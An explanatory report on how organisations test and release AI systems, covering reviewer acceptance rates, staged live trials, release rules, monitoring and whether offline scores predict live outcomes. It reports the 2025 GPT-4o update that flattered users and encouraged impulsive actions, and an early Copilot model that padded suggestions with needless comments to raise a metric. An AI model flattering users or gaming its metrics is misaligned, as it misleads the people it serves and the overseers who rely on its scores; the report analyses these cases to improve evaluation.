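Reviewers' taste also affects which fixes they accept. METR's maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes but rated about 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. They therefore thought many of the human fixes they rejected needed only a little more work, although another maintainer had once merged those fixes as they were. But taste does not seem to explain the gap between human and AI-written fixes. When the researchers counted every fix that was more than four-fifths of the way there as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still about half their benchmark scores.

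The evidence that reviewers reject work because they distrust AI is weaker. METR's maintainers did not know which fixes came from AI, although they may have guessed from the style, so distrust is unlikely to explain most of their rejections. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index do know which work is the professional's, but if they had rejected AI work on principle, the best score could hardly have risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

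Reviewers may examine work more closely when they know that AI wrote it. In He and colleagues' study, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer between the first human review and the merge and drew about 9% more human comments, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. Wariness of AI-written code could explain this, but so could code that was harder to understand or reviewers who were overloaded. At the Kenyan clinics, clinicians did not follow nearly a quarter of the tool's red alerts, although experts judged most alerts sound. Distrust and lack of time are both possible reasons.

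People can also trust a model too much. The typical reviewer at the software company approved about twice as many changes without comment as before but did not write more reviews with comments. Reviewers may therefore have accepted some of the additional changes only because they were reading less carefully.

### Turning rejections into requirements

The retailer can start by collecting 200 drafts that met every written requirement but staff threw away or rewrote. It also needs 200 drafts that staff sent unchanged, for the same types of request. Without the second set, it might blame the rejections on a feature that is just as common in good drafts.

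Two experienced staff members then review all 400, shuffled together with some replies written by colleagues, without knowing who wrote each reply or what happened to it. The share of colleagues' replies that they accept is the retailer's own version of the 68% baseline. If they reject a fifth of their colleagues' replies, the retailer should not expect them to accept every model draft.

For each rejection, the reviewers record each reason separately and mark whether it alone would have stopped them from sending the reply. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a similar division between "blockers", such as wrong behaviour or a change that goes beyond its scope, and lesser faults, such as poor readability, that would not necessarily stop a merge. The retailer can make blockers pass-or-fail requirements and count the lesser faults without letting them decide the result.

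The pattern of rejections suggests what to do next.

| What the reviewers find | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The draft breaks an existing requirement | The test missed it | Repair the test |
| Both reject it and give the same reason | A requirement is missing | Write the requirement and test it |
| One rejects it and the other would send it | Taste, or a vague standard | Choose a house style or leave it to staff |
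| Both would send it, but staff had rejected it | Distrust, haste or missing context | Ask the staff and run a labelling experiment |

In the labelling experiment, the retailer shows staff the same drafts, each randomly labelled as a colleague's or the model's. If staff accept 80% of the drafts labelled as a colleague's and 65% of those labelled as the model's, the label alone accounts for the 15-point difference. A new requirement would not remove that difference. The retailer should tell participants beforehand that some labels may be wrong, and send none of these replies to customers.

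Suppose both reviewers often complain that a draft does not say what will happen next, as in the reply about the late parcel that only told the customer to write again. The retailer can require every reply about an unresolved problem to name the next step, who will take it and by when. Before adopting this rule, the retailer should check how well it separates rejected drafts from accepted ones. If 120 of the 200 rejected drafts break the rule and only 20 of the 200 accepted ones do, it probably reflects something staff care about. If 110 of the accepted drafts also break it, the reviewers have probably not found the real reason for the rejections.

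The retailer should then repeat the check on new drafts, because it chose the rule after reading the first set. It should also let the model revise rejected drafts once, using the reviewer's comment, and record how many become acceptable. If the model can fix a fault after one comment, adding a line to the prompt may be enough to prevent it.

Some reasons for rejecting work cannot be put into words. A reply to a customer whose wedding present arrived broken can contain every required element and still sound cold. Mazeika and colleagues faced the same difficulty with design work and relied on human judgement. Three evaluators spend an average of 11.4 minutes each on a project, so scoring one agent on the 230 projects in the private test set takes about 130 hours of evaluator time.

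The retailer can limit the cost by having people judge only a random sample of the drafts that pass the written requirements, plus every draft in sensitive categories such as bereavement or injury. It should decide in advance how many drafts one person can read properly in a day. If the model produces more than staff can review, the retailer should hold some drafts back or pay for more reviewing time. Otherwise, its acceptance rate may rise simply because people have stopped reading.

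## Live trials, the release decision and re-testing

Once a version meets the retailer's revised requirements, the retailer can try it on real customers. It should do so in stages, because a fault that reaches 1% of customers does far less damage than one that reaches them all.

### From silent running to full release

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new system receives a copy of each live request, but nobody sees its answers. The retailer could have the model draft replies for a week while staff keep writing their own. The retailer would learn how often drafts time out or are malformed, what they cost, and whether live messages resemble its test set. Engineers must first disconnect any tool that takes real actions, or the hidden system could issue refunds.

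Live requests can be harder than stored ones. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier programming tool whose top five suggestions included the right one 90% of the time offline but 70% in live use. Silent running can reveal such a drop, because engineers can compare each hidden suggestion with what the programmer then typed. But it cannot show how people react to the output, and neither can an offline test.

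Next, a few of the organisation's staff use the system in their daily work, which software companies call dogfooding. At the retailer, a few supervisors could use the drafts to answer live messages. They would notice a cold tone or an awkward layout that no written requirement covers. However, they know the refund policy by heart, so they may correct a wrong rule that a new colleague would send.

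The retailer can then provide drafts for 1% of messages. This reveals frequent serious faults, but few others. If 1,000 messages produce no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be 0.3%.

A randomised trial is the first stage that can show whether drafts reduce repeat contacts. Suppose 30% of customers now write again within a week and the retailer wants to detect a fall to 28%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each group needs about

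n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.72)/0.02² ≈ 8,070 customers.

Randomising staff instead would require a larger sample, as in the user study. The trial should also run for whole weeks, since the mix of messages can differ between weekdays and weekends. Even a large trial does not detect harms that nobody measures or that appear after it ends.

If the trial succeeds, the retailer expands in steps, perhaps to 25% of messages and then to all of them. At larger volumes, rarer requests appear and the load grows, and over the months staff may read drafts less carefully. Comparing December with October would mix these effects with those of the Christmas rush, so the retailer should keep a small random group without drafts for a few months.

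The retailer needs to be able to roll back to the earlier configuration at every stage, so it should keep that configuration available and practise the switch. Rolling back cannot undo a refund that staff have already promised.

### GitHub's code-completion model

GitHub Copilot suggests code at the cursor while a programmer types. In 2025, GitHub released a new fine-tuned model for these suggestions, and GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company tested it.

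GitHub first inserted the model's suggestions into existing projects and counted how often the code still built and passed its tests. This catches a misspelled variable, such as "dataet" for "dataset". But the results did not always match developers' preferences, so a judge model also scored suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. Developers at GitHub and partner companies then compared models side by side in their own work and commented on readability, trust and "taste". Experts in particular programming languages also helped. Finally, GitHub ran A/B tests and released the model only after they showed statistically significant improvements.

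GitHub had aimed for the highest acceptance rate with the original Copilot model, meaning the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. It realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Suppose model X shows 100 suggestions of 10 characters each and programmers accept 40. Model Y shows 100 suggestions of 60 characters each, and programmers accept 30 but later delete a third of that text. X has the higher acceptance rate, 40% against 30%, but contributes only 400 characters to the finished code, while Y contributes 1,200.

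GitHub therefore added a count of characters that programmers accept and keep. This measure has the opposite weakness, because a model can score well on it by writing needlessly long suggestions. During reinforcement learning, an early version of the new model began writing longer suggestions filled with unnecessary comments. The computer ignores comments, so a test that only runs the code would not penalise them. GitHub changed the training to penalise unnecessary comments.

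The released model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Because both rose, a shift to short, easy suggestions or to padding probably does not explain the whole gain. Some of the gain may come from speed, since suggestions arrived with 35% less delay and programmers are unlikely to accept a suggestion that appears after they have typed the line themselves. The trial measured the effect of the whole release, including this speedup, rather than code quality alone.

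GitHub gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and neither measure shows whether the code later caused bugs. A rule that requires statistical significance also needs a minimum worthwhile gain, because with millions of users, even improvements too small to matter can be statistically significant.

### Fewer suggestions, more of them accepted

A second custom model predicts the next edit a programmer will want to make. GitHub first trained it on pull requests, but in internal testing it did worse than an untuned model and often suggested nothing. Pull requests contain finished changes, with few of the half-written steps that led to them and almost no examples of when to leave code alone. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions and trained the model on those.

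GitHub has since released three major updates. The first three columns of figures below come from A/B tests against the version then in use. The last column multiplies the first two, assuming that all are relative changes and that the shown rate is a share of the opportunities to make a suggestion.

| 2025 release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions per opportunity |
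|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

The April model made more suggestions and programmers accepted more of them. Programmers complained of too many suggestions, so GitHub made the May model offer fewer. Its acceptance rate rose by 23.2%, but the number of accepted suggestions did not change. In November, the number of accepted suggestions fell slightly. Programmers benefited from far fewer interruptions, but they got roughly the same amount of help, not 23% or 26% more.

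A model can raise its acceptance rate just by withholding low-confidence suggestions. If the retailer's model drafted replies only to easy messages, staff would accept a larger share of its drafts but still write every difficult reply themselves. The retailer should therefore also record the share of all messages that staff answer using a draft.

Between May and November, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace the May model. Only the most promising candidates reach an A/B test, which saves money and lowers the risk of a false positive by limiting the number of comparisons. A team that runs many trials should repeat the winning one before release.

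### What the acceptance rate predicted in 2022

In an earlier study, Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 Copilot users and matched 2,047 responses to records of how those people used the tool. The acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive people felt than any other measure, including whether accepted code was still there 30 seconds to ten minutes later.

The correlation was only 0.24, which means acceptance rates accounted for about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. Adding the number of characters accepted per hour improved the prediction slightly. The journal version, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, reports that the correlation was positive at every level of experience, so it was not due only to junior programmers accepting more suggestions and reporting larger gains.

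This conflicts less with GitHub's later decision than it seems to. The survey compared people using the same model, whereas a release decision compares models. Someone who accepts more suggestions than a colleague may well be getting more from the tool, but a new model could raise everyone's acceptance rate by offering shorter suggestions. The persistence rate also differed from retained characters because it was the share of accepted suggestions that survived, so a three-character suggestion counted as much as a whole function.

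METR's early-2025 trial showed that people can feel more productive without being so. Ziegler and colleagues recommend the acceptance rate for coarse monitoring, and it seems suitable for that, but it is much less safe as a training target or as the only measure in a release rule.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model had passed the company's review.

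The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the combination weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were concerned more about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable figures and released the model.

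The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A model that learns to please people when they rate it should do well in such a trial whether or not its advice is good. A larger sample would only have measured the same approval more precisely. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

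OpenAI had a written requirement against sycophancy but no release test for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has a whole section on this. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

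OpenAI then said it would:

- treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality changes as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other offline tests and A/B measures
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

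The case for listening to testers is strong here, but it rests on hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they object to half of all releases, an objection is only weak evidence that a release is bad. A company can measure how reliable objections are by recording each tester's view before release and checking later who was right.

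### Writing the release rule beforehand

The retailer should write its release rule before the live trial starts, as with the offline tests. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance guide to NIST's framework for generative AI, describes evaluation as comparing results with thresholds set in advance.

| Measure | Requirement for release |
|---|---|
| Customers who write again within a week | Fewer than without drafts, with the whole 95% interval below zero |
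| Replies that break policy | The 95% interval rules out a rise of two points or more |
| Staff time per reply | No more than 5% longer |
| Dangerous advice sent to a customer | One confirmed case pauses the trial |

The second row requires people to check replies from both groups without knowing which group each reply came from. If 2% of replies in each group break policy, checking about 770 from each gives an 80% chance of passing. The retailer should work out the sample size beforehand, because a good system can fail a guardrail for lack of data.

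The last row lets the retailer stop early only for harm. This can delay a good system, but it avoids the usual problem with repeated looks at the results, which is that they make a useless system more likely to pass.

The rule must also cover an inconclusive result. If the interval for the change in repeat contacts includes zero, the retailer could keep its current process or run one more trial, with its size set in advance, instead of extending the first.

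Someone will eventually want to override the rule, so the retailer should decide who may do that and in which direction. It could let the head of customer support delay a release that has met every requirement, and let nobody release a version that has failed a safety requirement. This asymmetry makes sense when waiting does little harm. If the current system is harming people, a delay prolongs that harm, and the person who orders the delay should have to weigh it.

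If the retailer delays the release because of a concern, it should use the time to test that concern. Suppose a supervisor feels that the drafts agree too readily with angry customers. The team could take a week to collect 100 messages that contain an unfair accusation, and count how often the drafts and the staff's own replies agree with the accusation. The supervisor may turn out to be wrong, but the retailer will have checked the concern directly instead of weighing it against an unrelated average.

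### What the release file records

A release file lets someone who was not involved work out later what the retailer released and why. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, published in August 2026, offers a useful order for the file. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation starts with its own objectives and builds an assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the qualities it wants to measure. NIST took comments on the draft until October 6, so details may change.

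Marks (2026) lists the framework's four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The retailer could use them as headings. The entries are illustrative, not NIST's wording.

| Stage | Entries in the retailer's file |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | The decision, the people it affects, the release rule and who may override it |
| Define and construct | The specification, the test sets and their origins, instructions to raters, the judge model and its error rates |
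| Apply and measure | The exact configuration, the dates, every result including those of rejected candidates, and departures from the plan |
| Synthesize and interrogate | The decision and its reasons, testers' objections, what nobody tested, the rollback plan and the events that require a new test |

NIST already asks organisations, in its older risk framework, to document their test sets, measures and tools (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.1*). Another team can use those records to repeat a test, but not to find out why anyone thought the test was relevant.

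Marks, a risk consultant, worries that organisations will turn the new framework into a checklist. NIST also warns in its draft that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target (Goodhart's law). Marks would ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measures, which assumptions affected the results and what it did not test. OpenAI, for example, had not tested for sycophancy, although its specification discouraged it.

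### Re-testing after a change

The release file describes one configuration at one time. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three NIST workshops with about 200 outside experts. It reports broad agreement that deployed systems need monitoring, but few trusted standards for doing it. How often to monitor is unsettled, so the retailer should re-test after certain events as well as at regular intervals.

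A new model version needs the full set of offline tests, fresh human labels to check the judge model, and usually another live trial. After a small prompt edit, the regression tests may be enough, unless the edit changes what staff see or do. If the model comes from a supplier, the retailer should also run a fixed set of messages through it several times every night. A sudden shift in the results may be the first sign that the supplier has changed something.

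Performance can also change while the configuration stays the same. If the retailer starts selling in another country, or gives the drafts to newly hired staff, it needs test cases and a small user study that include these new users. If a courier changes its deadlines, some answers in the test set may become wrong, so someone has to update them as well as the documents the model looks up.

Changes in the mix of requests can change which model scores higher. In the retailer's first comparison, the fine-tuned model scored 86.9% after weighting by traffic and the prompted model 83.3%. Suppose a product recall raises the share of messages about faulty or dangerous goods from 5% to 15%, and delivery questions fall from 70% to 60%. If each model's score on each type of request stays the same, the fine-tuned model averages 82.7% and the prompted model 82.9%. The retailer can detect this shift by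 tracking the share of each request type, without grading any drafts.

### Reviewing live output

Other kinds of drift show up only when someone reads the output. Each week, supervisors could grade a random sample of 200 drafts, including those that staff threw away. Suppose 90% are normally acceptable and the retailer investigates whenever 171 or fewer pass. If the true rate falls to 85%, the chance of an alarm is about 62% in the first week and about 85% within two weeks. If the rate stays at 90%, the retailer can still expect one or two false alarms a year.

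The retailer should add drafts that customers complained about, drafts that staff rewrote heavily and every message about a dangerous product. These help it find faults, but it must keep them out of the weekly pass rate, as with stress tests.

Human review gets harder as use grows, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. Reviewing a fixed-size random sample helps, because 200 drafts give nearly the same precision whether the retailer handles 10,000 or 100,000 messages a week. Finding rare faults still requires the targeted checks. Reviewers will also read private messages, so the retailer should remove names and addresses when reviewers do not need them and limit who can see the rest.

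One workshop participant told NIST that it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring found an anomaly. The retailer should name a person to receive each alarm and give them the authority to roll back. If the weekly pass rate drops, that person can first check whether the mix of messages, the documents or the supplier's model has changed. If a case of dangerous advice is confirmed, they should roll back at once and investigate afterwards.

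## When offline results can stand in for a live trial

The retailer's live trial needs about 16,000 customers and a week's wait for repeat contacts. After a year of prompt edits, the retailer will want to skip the trial for some of them and release them based only on a higher offline score. Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, works out what a company must know before it can skip the trial.

### Four claims about a score

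People who call an offline score valid may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What is compared | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A judge model agrees with people about single outputs | Outputs | People and the judge mark the same drafts |
| The score ranks models as people do | Models | Benchmark scores set beside human preferences |
| The score accounts for a new version's effect on each user | Users within one trial | Score and outcome measured on the same users |
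| Changes in the score predict changes in the live outcome | Past changes to the system | Offline and live results for many past changes |

Only the last claim can justify a release without a trial, because the retailer is deciding whether to make a change. If a judge agrees with supervisors on 95% of drafts, a higher score probably means better drafts by the supervisors' standard. But neither that agreement nor a ranking of models shows whether score gains of that size have reduced the number of customers who write again.

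The last two claims come from research on clinical trials, where a surrogate is a measurement that stands in for an outcome such as survival. A score has unit-level surrogacy if it accounts for the effect on each user, and trial-level surrogacy if changes in the score predict changes in the outcome. Schultzberg proves that a score can have either without the other.

Suppose a score measures how much detail a reply contains, and every new version affects customers only through that detail. Customers whose replies have the same score then do equally well whichever version they got, so the score has unit-level surrogacy. But if half of the changes add helpful detail, such as tracking information, and the other half add confusing detail, a version with a higher score has only a 50% chance of improving outcomes.

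A score can also predict live effects without unit-level surrogacy. Suppose every change raises the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, so the score change predicts the live effect perfectly. Unit-level surrogacy still fails if each customer's score is noisy, because customers with equal scores will do better on the better version.

Teams can rarely check unit-level surrogacy offline, because the score comes from stored cases and the outcome from live customers. Checking trial-level surrogacy requires only the average score and the average outcome for each past change.

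### A relationship hidden by noise

To check trial-level surrogacy, a company lists the offline and live effects of each of its past changes. The squared correlation between the two is the share of the variation in live effects that a straight-line prediction from the offline effects explains. But both effects are estimates, and their errors make the relationship look weaker than it is.

Schultzberg's running example is a support agent with 200 past changes. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points) and the true live effects a variance of 0.09. Measurement error adds 1 to the first and 0.09 to the second. If the errors are unrelated, they leave the covariance between the two effects at 0.465:

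true squared correlation = 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6

observed squared correlation = 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24.

Real variation makes up 80% of the observed variation in score effects and 50% of that in live effects, and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that knows its standard errors can correct for the noise by subtracting the error variances before it calculates the correlation. The correction is imprecise, though. In simulations with 200 changes, a true value of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, it was typically off by about 0.17.

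A weak raw correlation doesn't prove that a score is useless, because noise in either measurement can weaken the correlation. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.668 (0.45 when squared) between a judge model's scores and live results. To estimate the true correlation, a reader would need to know how noisy both measurements are.

### Release, reject or test

The corrected figures lead to a rule for new changes. Let x be the change in score that the team observes. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the live effect given x is also normal, with mean m(x) and variance v:

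m(x) = μ_Y + (C/A)(x − μ_S)

v = V_Y − C²/A.

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the score and the live outcome, C is the covariance, and V_Y is the variance of the live effects. A is the variance of the true score effects plus the error variance of the new offline test. The team releases a change without a trial if the chance that it does no good live is at most α, which happens when

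x ≥ μ_S + (z√v − μ_Y)A/C.

For a risk of 10%, z is 1.28. With average effects of 0.5 and 0.05 points, the threshold for release is 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) × 5/0.465, or 2.94 points. By the same reasoning, the team rejects any change that scores below −3.02. Under this rule, the team releases 14% of changes, rejects 6% and sends the other 80% to a trial.

| True squared correlation | Release above | Share released | Share rejected |
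|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | +4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% |

The 10% risk applies to a change exactly at the threshold. Changes further above it are safer, so about 5% of all releases would fail to help. A more precise offline test lowers the threshold. Halving the test's standard error from 1 point to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 2.36, while doubling it from 1 to 2 raises the threshold to 5.18.

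These figures assume the team knows the true averages and variances. When Schultzberg estimated them from simulated records and aimed for a 5% risk, the actual rate of bad releases exceeded 5% for a fifth of the records with 100 past changes and for 6% of those with 400. Few teams have run 400 live trials of comparable changes. The rule also covers only one outcome, so the retailer would need a separate record for policy breaches.

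### When past changes are a poor guide

The rule's strongest assumption is that the past changes and the new one come from the same population. Its other assumptions are that measurement errors average zero and are unrelated to each other, that the team knows the size of those errors, and that the true effects are normally distributed. A judge that is less accurate on one version violates the assumption about errors.

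Some violations only make the rule release fewer changes. When Schultzberg understated the standard errors by 20%, the rule released 4% of changes instead of 15%. Correlated errors are more dangerous, and a team can easily create them by scoring the same conversations that the live trial measures. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the estimate rose from 0.6 to 0.98 and 11.6% of releases failed to help, above the rule's 10% limit. The failure rate was highest, at 26%, when one change in five came from a hidden group with a different and weaker relationship.

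Pooling different kinds of change can produce a correlation between the offline score and the live outcome even when none exists within each kind. Suppose prompt edits average −3 on both measures, model replacements average +3 on both, and within each group the two effects are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Pooling equal numbers of each gives a covariance of 9 and variances of 10, so the squared correlation is 9²/(10 × 10), or 0.81. The score separates model replacements from prompt edits but is useless for choosing between two prompt edits. A team should therefore define its classes of change before calculating any correlations.

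A score tested at Meta behaved differently across classes. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user of an AI assistant would return within six hours. They combined its score with three other features known before a trial, including whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. They settled on the formula before comparing its predictions with 113 later results from eight A/B experiments.

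| Comparison | Measure | Clear predictions | Confirmed live | Opposite to live result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Different tiers (35) | Classifier alone | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| Different tiers (35) | Combined score | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Same tier (78) | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| Same tier (78) | Combined score | 42 | 25 | 0 |

For the remaining predictions, the live result was not statistically significant. The classifier was almost always wrong when the models came from different tiers, and the combined score corrected this mainly by including the tier. When the models came from the same tier, as they would after a prompt edit, live results confirmed 60% of the combined score's predictions, hardly more than for the classifier alone. Li and colleagues recommend using the score to choose which candidates to try first, but still relying on randomised experiments as the evidence for a launch.

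### Why some releases still need a trial

A company that follows Schultzberg's rule stops running trials on changes above the threshold. If its engineers then find ways to raise the score without helping customers, nobody will measure the resulting harm.

In a simulation of this, about 31% of releases failed to help, instead of the promised 10%. The company still ran trials on middling changes, but monitoring those trials revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. Schultzberg's remedy is a random audit, in which the company picks some of the changes it would have released anyway and runs an A/B test alongside the release. In the support-agent example, the audited releases should average a gain of 0.38 points, and a lower average is a warning. Auditing 40% of releases revealed the problem in 96% of simulations, after a median of 3.5 rounds of releases.

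The record can be incomplete even before a team starts using the rule, because many teams run live trials only on changes that passed an earlier offline check. Those changes vary less in score, so subtracting the measurement noise can remove more variation than the record contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this makes a true squared correlation of 0.6 appear to be 1. A team can correct for this if it knows what the earlier check was.

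### Headlines at Upworthy

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. Schultzberg removed tests with faulty randomisation or too few views and kept one change per test, which left 183 headline changes. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times on how clearly it conveyed what the reader would get, using a scale from 0 to 100.

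An estimated 93% of the variation in score effects and 74% of the variation in clicks was real, so noise can't explain a weak correlation between them. Even after correcting for noise, the squared correlation was 0.023. The release threshold was 134 points, more than the largest possible change of 100, so every headline needed a live trial under the rule.

That is how the rule should behave when a score has little predictive value, but the test is a poor guide to how well other scores would do. The judge rated clarity while the website measured clicks, and a headline may well get more clicks by holding back the point of the story. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) used the same archive and found that a language model's raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers. Calibrating the responses against human data closed the gap.

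### Nubank's judges

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, makes a much stronger claim for its offline scores. In a 2026 account of how it built AI agents for customer support, it concluded that its offline work reliably predicts results with customers. Its main example is an agent for customers in Brazil who ask where their new bank card is, which can look up the delivery and order a replacement.

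Nubank built five judges for this agent, each of which passes or fails a conversation on one question. Three operations analysts labelled every example and explained their decisions, and Nubank used the majority label. A program then used the explanations to rewrite each judge's prompt, and Nubank measured accuracy on the 30% of examples it had set aside. The table gives Nubank's figures for four of the judges. The fifth, which checks whether the agent fully resolved the problem, had 90 labelled conversations.

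| What the judge checks | Labelled conversations | Always choosing the commoner label | First prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handling of replacement cards | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Collecting the delivery address | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Short replies | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The first address prompt did worse than no judge. With it, the judge failed the agent for not asking for an address even when the customer had confirmed the one on file. The rewritten prompt, which grew from about 12 lines to 80, covers that case. But its 88.9% accuracy appears to be 24 correct out of 27, which gives a Wilson interval from 72% to 96%. Nubank's interval has zero width because it reflects only repeated runs on the same conversations. The judge for delivery data was still wrong more than a quarter of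 the time.

Nubank also checked whether different models gave the same verdicts on replacement cards. With the first prompt, kappa between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version was zero, because the smaller model gave every conversation the same label. The optimised prompt raised it to 0.745, and kappa between GPT-5 and o3 was 0.950. The optimised prompt is less ambiguous, but models can agree with one another and still be wrong about customers. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had judge models pick the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots of web pages. Kappa between judges with different models or prompts was 0.74 to 0.88, but only about 0.2 between each judge and the actual winners. Picking a winning page is harder than checking whether an agent asked for an address, so Nubank's judges may well do better, but their agreement with one another isn't evidence that they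 do.

### Nubank's results with customers

Nubank tried about ten variants of the card-delivery agent on real customers, starting each with 1% of traffic. It measured satisfaction by asking customers whether they would recommend the service and subtracting the percentage of detractors from that of promoters. It also measured self-service, the share of conversations that customers completed without asking for a person. Satisfaction rose by 37 points and self-service by 29. The baseline agent could only search help pages and transfer customers to staff, so these gains reflect new tools and newer models as well as better prompts.

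Nubank reports results for four other agents. All figures are in percentage points, and the last column compares the AI agent's satisfaction score with that of expert human agents.

| Use | Satisfaction | Self-service | Gap to human agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Card delivery | +37.0 | +29.0 | −10.0 |
| Overdue debt | +40.0 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
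| Explaining products | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

The gains in satisfaction come from A/B tests and are good evidence that customers preferred the new agents. The gap between AI and human agents is harder to interpret because the AI hands off difficult conversations, so human agents probably deal with harder problems and unhappier customers. The self-service rate doesn't measure whether customers had to come back.

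### Do Nubank's scores predict live results?

Nubank plotted each card-delivery variant's change in offline failure rate against its change in satisfaction, and described the correlation as strong. The two best variants cut failures by roughly 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by about 37, while another variant barely improved on either measure. This is the right kind of comparison for assessing trial-level surrogacy, and very few companies have published one. Because both measurements are noisy, the true relationship could be stronger than the plot suggests.

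Nubank's ten variants are still too little evidence to justify releasing changes without a trial. Even if ten independent variants had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95. Nubank's variants weren't independent, since each built on earlier ones. An agent that gains tools and better instructions month after month will probably improve on both the offline score and the live measure, and the two will then correlate even if the score is a poor guide to the effect of any single change. Nubank also compared every variant with the original baseline, whereas a release decision compares a new variant with the one in use.

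The variants also mix different kinds of change. Some added tools such as card replacement, others shortened the replies, and one pair compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-5. A few large improvements from new tools could produce most of the correlation, as the gap between two groups did in Schultzberg's example. To test whether the score predicts the effect of a prompt edit, Nubank would have to look only at the variants that edited the prompt, and there would be only a few of them.

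Finally, Nubank used the same scores to drop unpromising variants. Such screening usually weakens a raw correlation, so it doesn't account for Nubank's result. But it leaves little evidence about low-scoring variants, and Nubank can't tell how many of the dropped variants would have pleased customers.

A later, more cautious study from the bank, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), replaced customers with simulated ones and had judges score the conversations. For four versions of the card-delivery agent, scores from simulated and real conversations had a correlation of 0.74. Both sets of scores ranked the same versions first and last, but they ranked the middle two in opposite orders. A random ordering of four versions would match at least that closely one time in six. The comparison is also only between scores, so it doesn't show that either set predicts what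 customers do.

Nubank then ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 configurations to choose a new model for its card-management agent, and picked a version of Qwen3.5. Offline, this model completed more conversations than the GPT-5.2 model in use but failed far more often at looking up information (35.2% against 2.4%), so engineers revised its prompt before the trial. With real customers, self-service rose by 8.8 points and satisfaction changed by −1.2 points, with an interval from −4.0 to 1.6. In an earlier trial, when the card-management agent replaced a card-delivery agent, satisfaction had risen by 36.7 points and self-service by only 4.9. A score that predicts one of these outcomes may fail to predict the other, so a company needs separate evidence for each. Alcobaça and colleagues use simulation to decide which candidates to test in a trial, but still base releases on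 what customers do.

### Fewer and shorter trials

Nubank's and Meta's results give the retailer good reason to use its offline score in the same way. If it has ten new prompts and enough customers to test two, it would be sensible to test the two highest-scoring prompts that pass its guardrails. It should occasionally add a randomly chosen lower-scoring prompt that also passes the guardrails. Otherwise it will never learn whether its score rejects good prompts.

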